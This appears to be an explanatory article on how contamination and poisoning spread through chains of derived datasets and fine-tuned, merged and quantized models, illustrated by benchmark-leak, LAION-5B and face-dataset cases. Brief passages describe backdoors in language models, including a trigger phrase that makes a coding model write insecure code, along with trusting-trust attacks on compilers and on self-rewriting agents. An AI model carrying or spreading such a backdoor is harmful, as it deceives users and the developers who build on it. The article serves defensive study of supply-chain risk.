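# Transitive trust in datasets built from other datasets and models fine-tuned from others

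## How datasets and models come to depend on one another

Transitive trust means relying on a source's sources, and on their sources in turn, without checking them. It is normal in machine learning because few people build a dataset or model from scratch. Most people modify datasets that others collected or models that others trained, then publish the result for others to build on. Much of this exchange happens on model hubs, public sites such as Hugging Face where people upload and download large numbers of models and datasets. Datasets and models earlier in a chain of derivation are called upstream, and later ones are called downstream.

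### From training to quantization

A model consists of code, which specifies a long calculation, and weights, which are the numbers used in it. A large language model has billions of weights, and they largely determine its output. Training sets the weights. A program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired answer (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the desired answer is the next word or piece of a word. After enough repetitions, the weights reflect patterns in the text, but no weight is labeled with the text it came from.

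Pretraining, a long first round of training on a large general dataset, produces a base model. Since this is expensive, most developers take somebody else's base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a general image-recognition model that a developer trains on medical scans until it detects abnormalities in X-rays. In the version of fine-tuning it describes, most of the weights stay frozen and only the last few computations change. Developers of language models often update all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter.

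A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest method averages them number by number, which works only if the models have the same structure. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller version fits on an ordinary laptop. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation for the pages that describe models on its hub, lists these relations between a model and its parent: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version.

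### How datasets derive from other datasets

People make derived datasets by copying, filtering, rewriting or combining earlier ones. They also use models to write new records, called synthetic data. The model that generates the data is the teacher, and a model trained on that data is the student. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's answers is called distillation.

*OpenDataArena* (2025), from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers datasets for post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The team writes that most new open datasets of this kind recycle existing ones and that data made from scratch is scarce. Dataset makers reword old records, combine several into one, distill answers from a stronger model, or use rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to a question and a checker keeps the acceptable ones. The team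 therefore represents lineage, the record of what an item was made from and how, as a directed graph in which each dataset is a point and an arrow runs from each source to each dataset derived from it.

### An invented chain

A small example puts datasets and models into one picture. Suppose that a different person or company carries out each step.

| Item | What it is | Direct sources |
|---|---|---|
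| P | Public prompts (questions and requests) | Various websites |
| A | The teacher model | Training data that its developer has not published |
| S | Synthetic dataset: the prompts with A's answers | P and A |
| M | Training mixture | S and several other datasets |
| C | Base model | Its own pretraining data |
| B | Fine-tuned model | C and M |
| D | Merged model | B and another fine-tuned copy of C |
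| E | Quantized model | D |

A small firm downloads E and builds a product on it. E's page correctly lists D as its parent, but to learn that A was involved, the firm must trace E to D, D to B, B to M, M to S and S to A. Each of these five steps depends on a stranger having recorded the link. A is also easy to miss because it shaped the training data but none of its weights are in E.

Several kinds of record could help the firm. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a given step on given inputs. Chaudhuri and colleagues also distinguish lineage from provenance, which in their usage is broader and includes details of the computing infrastructure and cryptographic signatures for inputs and outputs. Roughly, they want signed provenance to show how components were combined, which a list of components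 doesn't show.

### Four routes downstream

Something unwanted near the top of this chain can reach the firm by four routes, of which copied records are the easiest to trace. If P contains a question from a published exam, S contains it too, and so does M unless a filter removes it. Anyone with both datasets and enough patience can find the match by comparing them.

Generated output has no such match. Suppose A habitually recommends one brand of medicine. B acquires the habit from new answers that A generated when it produced S, so there is no upstream record to find. The fault may also lie in a pattern across thousands of answers, each harmless by itself.

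Inherited weights connect C to B, D and E, with no dataset involved. Anyone who fine-tunes C starts with a complete copy of its weights, including whatever its training left in them.

The last route is the files and code packaged with a model, which can do harm as any software can. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, can run code when a program opens the file. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend SafeTensors, a safer format, and warn that some other widely used packages can also run arbitrary code. Unlike the other three routes, this one may stop at the person who makes the merge. Malicious code in B's file would run on that person's computer, but if they then save only the merged weights to a new file, the code does not reach E unless it tampered with the output.

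### The arithmetic of dilution

For copied records, one can calculate how much arrives. Let c_0 be the share of bad records in the original dataset. At each step i somebody filters the data and mixes what is left with other data. Write s_i for the share of the bad records that survives the filter, and w_i for the weight of the filtered data in the new mixture. After k steps the share is

c_k = c_0 × (s_1 × w_1) × (s_2 × w_2) × … × (s_k × w_k)

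Suppose 1% of the records in S are bad, half of these pass the filter, and S makes up 10% of M. The bad share of M is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. A second step with the same filter pass rate and mixing share would reduce it to 0.0025%.

This is perhaps more reassuring than it should be. The formula assumes that the filter removes no good records and that the other ingredients are clean. A crude filter that discards half of all records, good and bad alike, leaves the bad records' share at 1%. (In that case s_i has to be the survival rate of the bad records divided by the survival rate of all records.) The formula also follows only one path, while real lineage graphs have many. If M draws another 10% from a dataset that is half a copy of S, the same bad records arrive by a second path. With the same filter they add 0.025%, for a total of 0.075%. A small share can also be a large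 number of records. In a mixture of a million records, 0.05% is 500 records, and adding clean text later lowers their share but not their number. This matters because some experiments find that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

None of this arithmetic applies to inherited weights. Write B′ for the other fine-tuned copy of C that goes into the merge, and let D be a plain average. Then, weight by weight,

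D = ½B + ½B′ = C + ½(B − C) + ½(B′ − C)

Averaging two models fine-tuned from C halves the changes each fine-tuning made but keeps C in full. If C had a hidden fault that neither round of fine-tuning overwrote, both parents have it, and averaging them does not weaken it. Halving a change in the weights also doesn't necessarily halve its effect on behavior, because a model's output is not proportional to its weights. A learned behavior may survive a merge intact, weaken, or vanish. The same is true of further fine-tuning, which shifts the weights, and quantization, which rounds them. Multiplying shares can't show how much of a behavior remains, so the only way to find out is to test the model.

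The formula also fits generated output poorly. If A's habit affects every answer in S, the starting share is arguably 100%, and a filter for bad records would find none to remove.

### Contamination and poisoning

So far "bad" has covered two different things. One is contamination, which is unwanted material that got into the training data without anyone intending harm. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean the accidental inclusion in pretraining data of samples from benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. The wider sense also includes material such as illegal images collected in a web crawl.

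Test questions that enter training data can make scores misleading. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. They call contamination direct when the test item itself reached the training data in any form, including a paraphrase or a translation. They call it derivative when only the source material did, as when a private medical test draws on published case reports that are also in a web crawl. Keeping the test secret prevents direct contamination but not derivative contamination. Secrecy is also hard to maintain along a chain of datasets and models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that even benchmarks with restricted access may enter training indirectly, when developers aggregate datasets, distill models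 or continue pretraining.

Poisoning means deliberately altering training data or weights to change how a model behaves. One common aim is to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, a coding model might write insecure programs only when the request contains a certain phrase. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes poisoning and excludes flaws that don't involve an adversary. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the term more broadly, writing of data that someone could poison "maliciously or inadvertently".

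A curator can estimate how much accidental contamination a filter lets through by trying it on a sample. That estimate may be worthless against an attack, because a poisoner who knows the filter can write records that pass it. After the first step, an observer can learn very little from intent, because whoever copies a poisoned S into M does so in good faith and spreads the poison just as effectively.

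### Trusting trust

Computer scientists worried about this kind of reliance long before model hubs existed. Trust is transitive if, whenever one party trusts a second and the second trusts a third, the first thereby trusts the third. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) argued that security engineers should not accept this property. They were concerned that the second party could add to the first party's assumptions without the first party's consent, and sometimes without its knowledge. The firm that uses E is in this position, because it came to depend on A when the maker of M decided to include S.

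The classic statement of the problem is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system. It concerns compilers, the programs that turn human-readable source code into the binary code that a machine runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so each new version was compiled by an older one. Thompson first showed a harmless consequence. To add a symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer writes its numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number with the symbol in the source, because the existing binary supplies the value. Each later binary gets the number from the one before it, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

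A malicious change can travel in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to the attacker. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this change, so Thompson added another that made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes into the new binary. After one compilation, the attacker could remove both changes from the source, and every later compiler built from it with the tampered binary would still carry the backdoor. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

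The attack also works through tools other than compilers. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tampered with one copy of strip, a utility that removes unneeded information from programs. They placed it among the ready-made binaries used to build NixOS, a version of Linux. Each tampered copy of strip infected the next. In the finished installer, 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that could run from the command line carried the attack's mark. The exception was Firefox, whose build skips strip.

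The comparison with AI holds best for A. Like a compiler, A helped make the finished product but is not part of it, and a person who inspects only the last step will find nothing wrong. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) contends that weights are arguably even harder to inspect, because a model's behavior emerges from numbers that are hard to analyze. An expert can take a suspicious binary apart and work out what it does, but Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that one can observe a model's behavior on only a small fraction of possible inputs.

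The comparison is weaker for remedies. Programmers can rebuild a compiler with a second, independent compiler and check that the results agree. They can make builds reproducible, so that anyone who repeats one gets a bit-for-bit identical file. They can also shrink the initial set of binaries they have to trust without checking, in one project to a few hundred bytes. Even in software, though, Malka and colleagues explain that their attack passes the first two checks if both builds use the same tampered copy of the strip tool. Models are harder to check. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, training often involves improvised steps that no central configuration records, repeating it is expensive and hard to do exactly, and datasets may change without a new version number. Models also have no source code that specifies what their weights should do.

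Thompson's backdoor reproduced itself exactly every time, but learned behavior is passed on less reliably, which is one advantage for the user. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tried a similar attack on AI coding agents that rewrite themselves, and its success depended on factors outside the attacker's control. Someone who discovers a backdoor in C therefore cannot tell from that alone whether E has it too.

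## Case reports of contamination that spread

Nobody keeps a register of faults that have spread through real chains of datasets and models. The evidence is scattered across forum threads, corrections and news stories from people who noticed something odd and looked for its source. One well-traced case is enough to prove that a route is real, but even a hundred would not show how common it is, because people look where something already seems wrong, such as the top of a ranking, and can look only where the data is open. Case reports are also weak evidence about effects. Measuring what a few bad records did to a model would require retraining it without them, and nobody in the cases below reported doing so.

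### How TruthfulQA questions reached the leaderboard

The TruthfulQA benchmark tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. It has only 817 questions, according to *TruthfulQA-MC*, Stanford AIMS's archive of results on it. In 2023, it was one of the tests averaged to produce the overall score on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

UltraFeedback is a preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with several models' answers and ratings of those answers. Developers use the ratings to pair better answers with worse ones, then fine-tune a model to favor the better ones, often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Some of UltraFeedback's prompts were TruthfulQA questions.

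In late 2023, natolambert reported the overlap to the leaderboard's maintainers in a post titled *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. Two models named in the post had been trained on UltraFeedback: Hugging Face's own assistant, Zephyr-7b-beta, and a model that the research institute AI2 was still building. natolambert thought the overlap probably gave such models an unrealistic boost. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models and later closed the thread for inactivity.

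In December a much longer thread, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, reported the same questions in Nectar, a newer preference dataset that had taken some of its prompts from UltraFeedback. Nectar's records have a field for the source of the prompt, and some list TruthfulQA. People had trained on Nectar even though anyone could have found the questions by checking this field.

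One user went through the twenty highest-ranked models and listed ten that seemed to trace back to the two datasets. Two were false alarms. Upstage had trained SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback from which AI2 had removed the TruthfulQA prompts, and the other model was fine-tuned from SOLAR. Of the remaining eight, only LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO had been trained directly on Nectar. The rest were apparently merges or modified copies of LeoScorpius and its descendants, though the user relied on memory for two of them because their model pages had disappeared.

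The ranking helps explain why the count was as high as eight out of twenty. Merging had become so easy that people combined whichever models scored highest. A model that had seen TruthfulQA questions was more likely to score high, and so more likely to be merged into others. One user described merges of merges containing eight or more models. Contamination raised the scores people used to choose models, so estimates of dilution that assume they chose without regard to it do not apply here.

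### One chain to its end

MistralTrix-v1 is a small language model by CultriX, a self-described amateur. Around the turn of the year, a user called kno10 questioned the model in its leaderboard thread, and the exchange ended with a proposed full chain of descent linking it to the benchmark.

| Item | How it derives from the item above | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The original benchmark | Not applicable |
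| Nectar | Includes the benchmark's questions as prompts | Source field in the dataset |
| LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO | Fine-tuned on Nectar | Users' reports |
| trinity-v1 | Merge that includes LeoScorpius | Users' reports |
| go-bruins-v2.1.1 | Modified copy of trinity-v1 | Users' reports |
| quantum-dpo-v0.1 | Modified copy of go-bruins | A screenshot in the December thread |
| GML-Mistral-merged-v1 | Merge | Its page names a parent called quantum-v0.01 |
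| MistralTrix-v1 | Fine-tuned from GML-Mistral-merged on a dataset from Intel | Public training notebook |

CultriX's own contribution was about an hour of fine-tuning, seven steps away from TruthfulQA. kno10 had first alleged that the model used a different contaminated dataset, but CultriX's notebook showed that it had not.

The evidence is weakest for the link between the two quantum models. GML-Mistral-merged's page lists quantum-v0.01 as a parent, but the December thread traced quantum-dpo-v0.1, and nobody in the exchange showed that these are the same model or that one came from the other. The maintainers had flagged quantum-v0.01 as contaminated and linked to the December thread as the source. CultriX searched that thread for the name and found only kno10's recent post. The reference to quantum-dpo-v0.1 was in a screenshot, which a text search can't find. A maintainer admitted that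 there was no easy way to recover the reason for the flag, and wrote to the model's makers to ask.

Descent from a contaminated model also doesn't prove that a model's scores are inflated, because a merge can weaken what a parent learned, and two merges separate LeoScorpius from MistralTrix. kno10 proposed testing the model, which would have been better evidence than the family tree. CultriX, who had not known that the data might be contaminated, accepted the chain as fair grounds for suspicion and wondered how many other models on the leaderboard would look the same if someone investigated them as thoroughly.

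### Flags, tests and cleaned datasets

A flag marked a model's leaderboard entry and linked to a discussion, and the maintainers began to hide flagged models from the default view. For the December list, they had evidence beyond the models' ancestry. According to *Potential data contamination*, a maintainer ran an unfinished detection tool on the suspected models and reported that they were contaminated with at least TruthfulQA.

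The tool compares a model with a reference model. One user ran it on trinity-v1, with the base model Mistral-7B as the reference, and got a score of 0.95 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Another user had suggested manually checking any model that scored above 0.9. Since the complaint about Nectar concerned TruthfulQA, this result points to either a second leak or a false alarm. The maintainers called detection an open research problem. Testing every model on the leaderboard would have taken a lot of computing, because the tool needed detailed outputs that the leaderboard had not saved.

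Choosing the right reference requires knowing what the model came from. The user who pointed this out added that if every model page stated its lineage, the maintainers could test a few popular ancestors instead of hundreds of descendants.

Volunteers did much of the tracing by hand. In the thread *Garrulus and Turdus based models*, MichaelKarpe listed merges made from two models known to be contaminated. Turdus's author had openly described it as a less contaminated version of an earlier model, but people still merged it. One entry on the list was a merge of a merge of Garrulus. Another user in the thread wanted to report more but was new to the site and could post only once every 24 hours.

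Informal tracing also produced mistakes. One user listed Zephyr among the models fine-tuned on Nectar, although natolambert had already reported that it was trained on UltraFeedback. The user's comment appears under rishiraj's essay *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, which is about a model called Marcoroni-7B-v3. The evidence against Marcoroni was circumstantial. Another model in its family had been flagged, and a user in the December thread noted that Marcoroni scored 5 points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it was fine-tuned from. By the time its makers deleted it, many people had merged it into other models, and the maintainers usually did not flag models that no longer existed. The deletion therefore removed the model that someone would most want to test and left its descendants on the board.

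Those descendants included Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B, by Maxime Labonne, whose teaching materials many beginners used. A commenter traced both models back through three earlier merges to Marcoroni. Labonne wrote that all such models should be flagged, including Labonne's own, and began rebuilding the "merge pyramid" on other parents. A maintainer called this a metadata problem, since the leaderboard had no good way to make people declare their fine-tuning data or parent models.

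Repairing the dataset was comparatively simple. AI2 and the data company Argilla each published a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, and YodelJudo, in *TruthfulQA contamination*, asked the makers of one affected model whether they would train a second version of it on either cleaned version. SOLAR is evidence that cleaning worked for people who had yet to train, but it did nothing for models already trained on the old data.

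### Whether questions alone are contamination

The threads reported finding TruthfulQA's prompts. The answers beside them came from models, not from the benchmark, so one can reasonably ask whether anything had leaked. A maintainer explained contamination to a newcomer as memorizing the answers to a particular math test, which can't be done from the questions alone.

But preference training pairs each question with a better and a worse answer, and if the ratings are any good, the better answer will often be the true one. The model is then trained, with feedback, on the exact questions in the test. This counts as direct contamination under Angulo and colleagues' definition, which covers a test item in any form. That seems right for a leaderboard, whose purpose is to compare models on equal terms.

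It is harder to say how much the contamination mattered. Several users defended the flagged models because they worked well. One had found go-bruins the best small model for humor and emotional context, and asked what percentage of the dataset the TruthfulQA prompts made up. Another argued that a handful of leaked math problems could not add two points on ARC, a separate test of science questions, so at least some of the improvement had to be real. A critic replied that go-bruins was good for its size, but guessed that its true average was nearer 66 than the 75 on the leaderboard. Both sides may have been right, since a model can improve by less than its score suggests.

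A high TruthfulQA score is also weak evidence of contamination by itself. Preference training tends to reward careful answers, and so does TruthfulQA, so scores would probably rise somewhat even with a clean dataset. Training the same model on UltraFeedback with and without the 817 questions would separate this effect from contamination.

### Soofi and a misleading label

In July 2026 a German research consortium had to withdraw benchmark results for Soofi S, a language model for German and English. In their revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain that the training data included paraphrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. They had also used GPQA to evaluate the model, so they had tested it partly on material it was trained on.

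The Soofi team introduced the GPQA questions itself, whereas the Omni-MATH benchmark questions leaked through a series of mathematics datasets. The team had built a dataset called QA-base from the training portions of 25 benchmarks, paraphrased in English and German. GPQA has no training portion, because its makers published all of it for evaluation, but they published it as a single block with Hugging Face's default label, "train". The team's program selected data by label, so it included the whole test. The same mistake let in three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, though the team had not reported scores on those.

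The chain is short, running from GPQA to QA-base to Soofi S. It still involves transitive trust, because the program relied on a label that nobody had deliberately given a meaning. The team wrote that checking the label was its own responsibility.

QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for annealing, the last main stage of pretraining, and GPQA was only one part of QA-base. During annealing, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose from 32.3 to 43.4. The team had been watching this score and saw nothing strange, because it didn't jump suddenly and other scores were rising too. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points. These figures don't show how many of the 11 points gained on GPQA-Diamond were genuine. Outsiders discovered the problem shortly after the data was published, when they read QA-base and recognized the questions.

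Droste and colleagues removed the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison and published a corrected QA-base. They now check each benchmark against a list of genuine training portions, which addresses the cause. They also screen training mixtures for word sequences shared with their tests. This would catch copied questions but could easily miss paraphrased and translated ones, which is how the GPQA questions got into the training data. The corrections don't include retraining, so Soofi S still has whatever it learned from GPQA, and any model fine-tuned from it starts with that too.

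### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The second case involves contamination in the wider sense. The German nonprofit LAION compiled LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion images on the web, from Common Crawl, a large public web crawl. The index consists of links, captions and some automatic ratings, so anyone training on it must download the images. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

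Searching for child sexual abuse material is illegal for most people, which is partly why earlier suspicions had remained anecdotal. In an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described a way around this. Without looking at the images, the researchers took the links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes a fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such images, checked the matches.

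The team then searched for images similar to the confirmed hits, using the numerical representation of each image's content that came with LAION-5B. This search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. To find images that were not in any database, they ran a classifier from the child safety group Thorn and sent the top results to the Canadian center. Finally, they compared the exact file fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if even one pixel has changed, but the dataset was so large that this comparison still found some matches.

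The team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organizations had validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. Thiel considered this an undercount because about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and a model trained earlier could have learned from images that were no longer available. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times as large.

LAION (2024) disputes such extrapolations. Working with the Canadian center and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, it compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints and found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. It calls this an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, but the bound applies only to images on the partners' lists. Those lists can't include abuse images that nobody has reported, and the method detected only exact matches. At least 1,400 of the 3,114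 fingerprints that Thiel supplied matched nothing in LAION's records, perhaps because the files had changed. LAION's figure and Thiel's guess therefore measure different things, so neither rules out the other.

### Withdrawing and cleaning the dataset

LAION took the dataset down on December 19, 2023, a day before Stanford published the report, and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist, weeks or months after Stanford knew of the problem. The takedown affected only the copies LAION controlled. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority hosts the images in an open dataset of this kind.

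Thiel initially expected to clean the data by finding and deleting the bad links. But the datasets were stored in repositories that record every change, so removing only those links would have given readers a list of them.

LAION solved this by removing far more entries than it needed to. On August 30, 2024, it released Re-LAION-5B in two versions. For the larger one, it used the classifier's ratings and a keyword filter to remove about 65 million entries, including the few thousand bad links. The smaller version leaves out about 176 million, including most pornography. Someone with an old copy can compare it with the new index and delete whatever the new index lacks, without learning which of the deleted entries were the bad links. This is the best repair in any of these cases because it gives owners of derived datasets a procedure as well as a warning.

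Maintainers of derived datasets still have to remove the flagged material themselves, and a later user may be unable to tell whether they did. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, mattmdjaga asked LAION about one of its own derived datasets. A LAION member believed that an automatic filter had removed as much as possible, but did not think LAION had all the American center's fingerprints.

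### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad sample of LAION-5B that included pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, which funded the work, said it had filtered the data before training. The company did not say how many of the images in question the filter had caught.

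The abuse images may not explain what the model can do. According to the Stanford report, which 404 Media quotes, a model that has learned about sexual activity from one set of pictures and about children from another can combine the two. The report concludes only that the abuse images "likely" had some further influence. A model trained on LAION-5B without the 2,236 links might therefore be nearly as dangerous, so Thiel wanted more drastic changes to the datasets, such as removing all explicit material or all pictures of children.

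The report also recommended that hosts stop distributing models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without safety measures. Fortune (2023) quoted Thiel urging legitimate platforms to stop offering the model itself. Little happened for eight months, until the company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained research models and did not mention abuse images.

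People who had written software around Runway's page noticed at once. muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down* on another model's page, telling users to switch to something else. Copies were easy to find. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on one Hugging Face page describes it as a mirror of the deleted repository with no connection to Runway. Another page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, points to a file with the same fingerprint as Runway's original. Users could therefore confirm, with a check normally used to avoid tampered files, that they were getting the withdrawn model unchanged. Versions converted for particular kinds of hardware also stayed up, including Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5* and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*.

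Nobody has an exact count of the fine-tuned copies. In late 2023, Thiel estimated that there were "probably thousands", many of them on the site CivitAI and many tuned to produce explicit images. At that time Thiel knew of no platform that had removed any. Runway's decision eight months later did not affect them, since a fine-tuned model that includes its own weights works without the original page.

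### What outlived MS-Celeb-1M

The same thing had happened to face datasets several years earlier. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million images of about 100,000 people. They were supposed to be celebrities, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that many were simply people whose work required an online presence. Microsoft took the dataset down in June 2019 and, according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), explained that the research challenge had ended.

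By the time MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, a group at Imperial College London had derived a version with cropped and aligned faces from a "cleaned" subset. The group offered this version as training data for a competition at a major conference that year, along with models already trained on it. The cleaning did not address the objection that the people in MS-Celeb-1M had never agreed to take part. Other researchers used the withdrawn images to build new datasets for studying racial fairness. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that the original also remained available through a file-sharing site for academics.

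Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analyzed nearly 1,000 papers that cite MS-Celeb-1M or either of two other face and person datasets. One was DukeMTMC, video of people on Duke University's campus, which the university's researchers also withdrew in June 2019. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same three researchers had found at least 135 papers published after that date that used DukeMTMC. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports that 116 of these, about 86%, used derived datasets. Stopping every download of the original would therefore not have prevented most of this use.

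Use of a withdrawn dataset may fade with time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and its own search in December 2022 found four. However, that search started from dataset names and relied partly on Google, so it could easily have missed projects that used a derivative under another name.

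### Correcting the source and correcting what came from it

Correcting a source helps people who download it later, but it helps earlier users only if they hear about the correction, can tell which of their records it affects, and are willing to act. None of the publishers in these cases had a list of people to notify. Derived datasets often have new names, and some have altered records. LAION's comparison works for a derivative that kept the original links, but a dataset of cropped faces or paraphrased questions may have nothing left to compare.

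Model weights are even harder to fix, because no list of deletions exists for them. Someone with a contaminated model can retrain it on clean data, withdraw it, or publish a warning and leave it unchanged. The Soofi team published a warning, and Runway withdrew its copy, with the results described above. Labonne came closest to retraining by building new merges from other parents, but told rishiraj and the other commenters that the old models should stay on the hub and be hidden only from the default leaderboard view. The old models still seemed to perform better than the clean ones.

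## Surveys of dataset and model lineage

A survey looks for the sources of every dataset or model on a list, whereas the case reports started from something suspicious. This lets a survey show how common shared ancestry is within that list. Most surveys rely on what makers have written about their own work. A few also compare the data itself, which catches some links the makers left out.

### A graph of 430 datasets

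In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) mapped the ancestry of text datasets for post-training. They started with 83 datasets covering mathematics, programming, science and general conversation, chosen mainly by downloads, likes and citations. The sample therefore represents influential datasets rather than typical ones, and an obscure dataset appears only if a popular one drew on it.

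Agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out one part of a job, do most of the reading. For each dataset, the system checks that it exists on Hugging Face and works out a release date. One agent reads the dataset's page and looks for links to code, blog posts and papers, which other agents fetch and clean up. A group of agents then reads all this text and lists the datasets used to build the dataset, leaving out any mentioned only for comparison or testing. Each entry gives the source, how the makers used it, the supporting evidence and a confidence rating. A final agent merges duplicates, matches informal names to Hugging Face pages, and deletes any entry whose source is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. People review the low-confidence entries. The system then repeats the process for each source until it reaches datasets that have no recorded sources or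 date from before 2020.

The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links. An earlier run by the same group, described in *OpenDataArena*, started from 70 datasets and produced a graph of 411 datasets and 941 links. The later run started from 13 more datasets, but its graph had only 19 more in total. Although the starting lists were chosen slightly differently, this suggests that popular datasets share most of their ancestors.

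Reuse is most common among mathematics datasets. Nineteen datasets in the graph draw directly on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 14 draw on GSM8K. NuminaMath-CoT, which derives from these older collections, is already a source for another 13. Only 38% of the mathematics datasets have no recorded source, compared with 68% of the general ones.

Li and colleagues also count the new general datasets with no recorded source, and the number fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025. They conclude that the collection of broad new text has leveled off. That may be right, but a source enters the graph only when a later dataset uses it, and the newest sources have had the least time to be used.

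Some dataset makers use the same source twice, apparently without noticing. Fast-Math-R1-SFT combines OpenR1-Math-220k with Light-R1-SFTData, which already draws on OpenR1. This is a real example of the second path from the arithmetic of dilution. Li and colleagues counted exact repeats of whole records and found that such overlaps made 5.3% of Fast-Math-R1-SFT redundant. The figure was above 1% for 17 of the 83 datasets, including open-instruct-v1, where it was 46%.

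Individual links may be unreliable for several reasons. Language models sometimes invent things, and the paper gives no error rate for the finished graph. When a dataset's page describes it only as "based on" another, the agents guess the relation or record it as direct copying. Some dates are also wrong. For example, the paper lists FineWeb, a huge collection of web text that Hugging Face published in 2024, under September 2021. Since the system uses dates to delete impossible links, a mistake like this could remove a real one.

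The summary statistics also call for caution. The mathematics datasets had an average depth of 5.18 steps in the December 2025 run and 2.92 in the April 2026 run. Chains can't have shortened that much in four months, so the two averages probably measure different things. *OpenDataArena* also reports 435 sources for one dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, although the graph contains only 411 datasets. The count presumably includes some sources more than once because they reach the dataset by several paths.

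### From Omni-MATH into Caco-1.3M

Omni-MATH, the benchmark that reached Soofi S through a series of datasets, contains 4,406 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Li and colleagues used their graph to identify datasets that might have inherited these problems, then searched those datasets for exact copies.

| Dataset | Omni-MATH problems found | Share of the benchmark | Documented route |
|---|---|---|---|
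| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | 4,265 | 96.80% | Direct, and through DeepScaleR |
| DeepScaleR | 3,502 | 79.48% | Direct |
| Big-Math | 2,554 | 57.97% | Direct |
| Caco-1.3M | 1,672 | 37.95% | Through DeepScaleR and Big-Math |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 1,275 | 28.94% | Through Big-Math |
| SYNTHETIC-2-SFT | 1,014 | 23.01% | Through Skywork |
| Fast-Math-R1-SFT | 214 | 4.86% | Through Light-R1 |
| Light-R1-SFTData | 122 | 2.77% | Direct, and through two other datasets |

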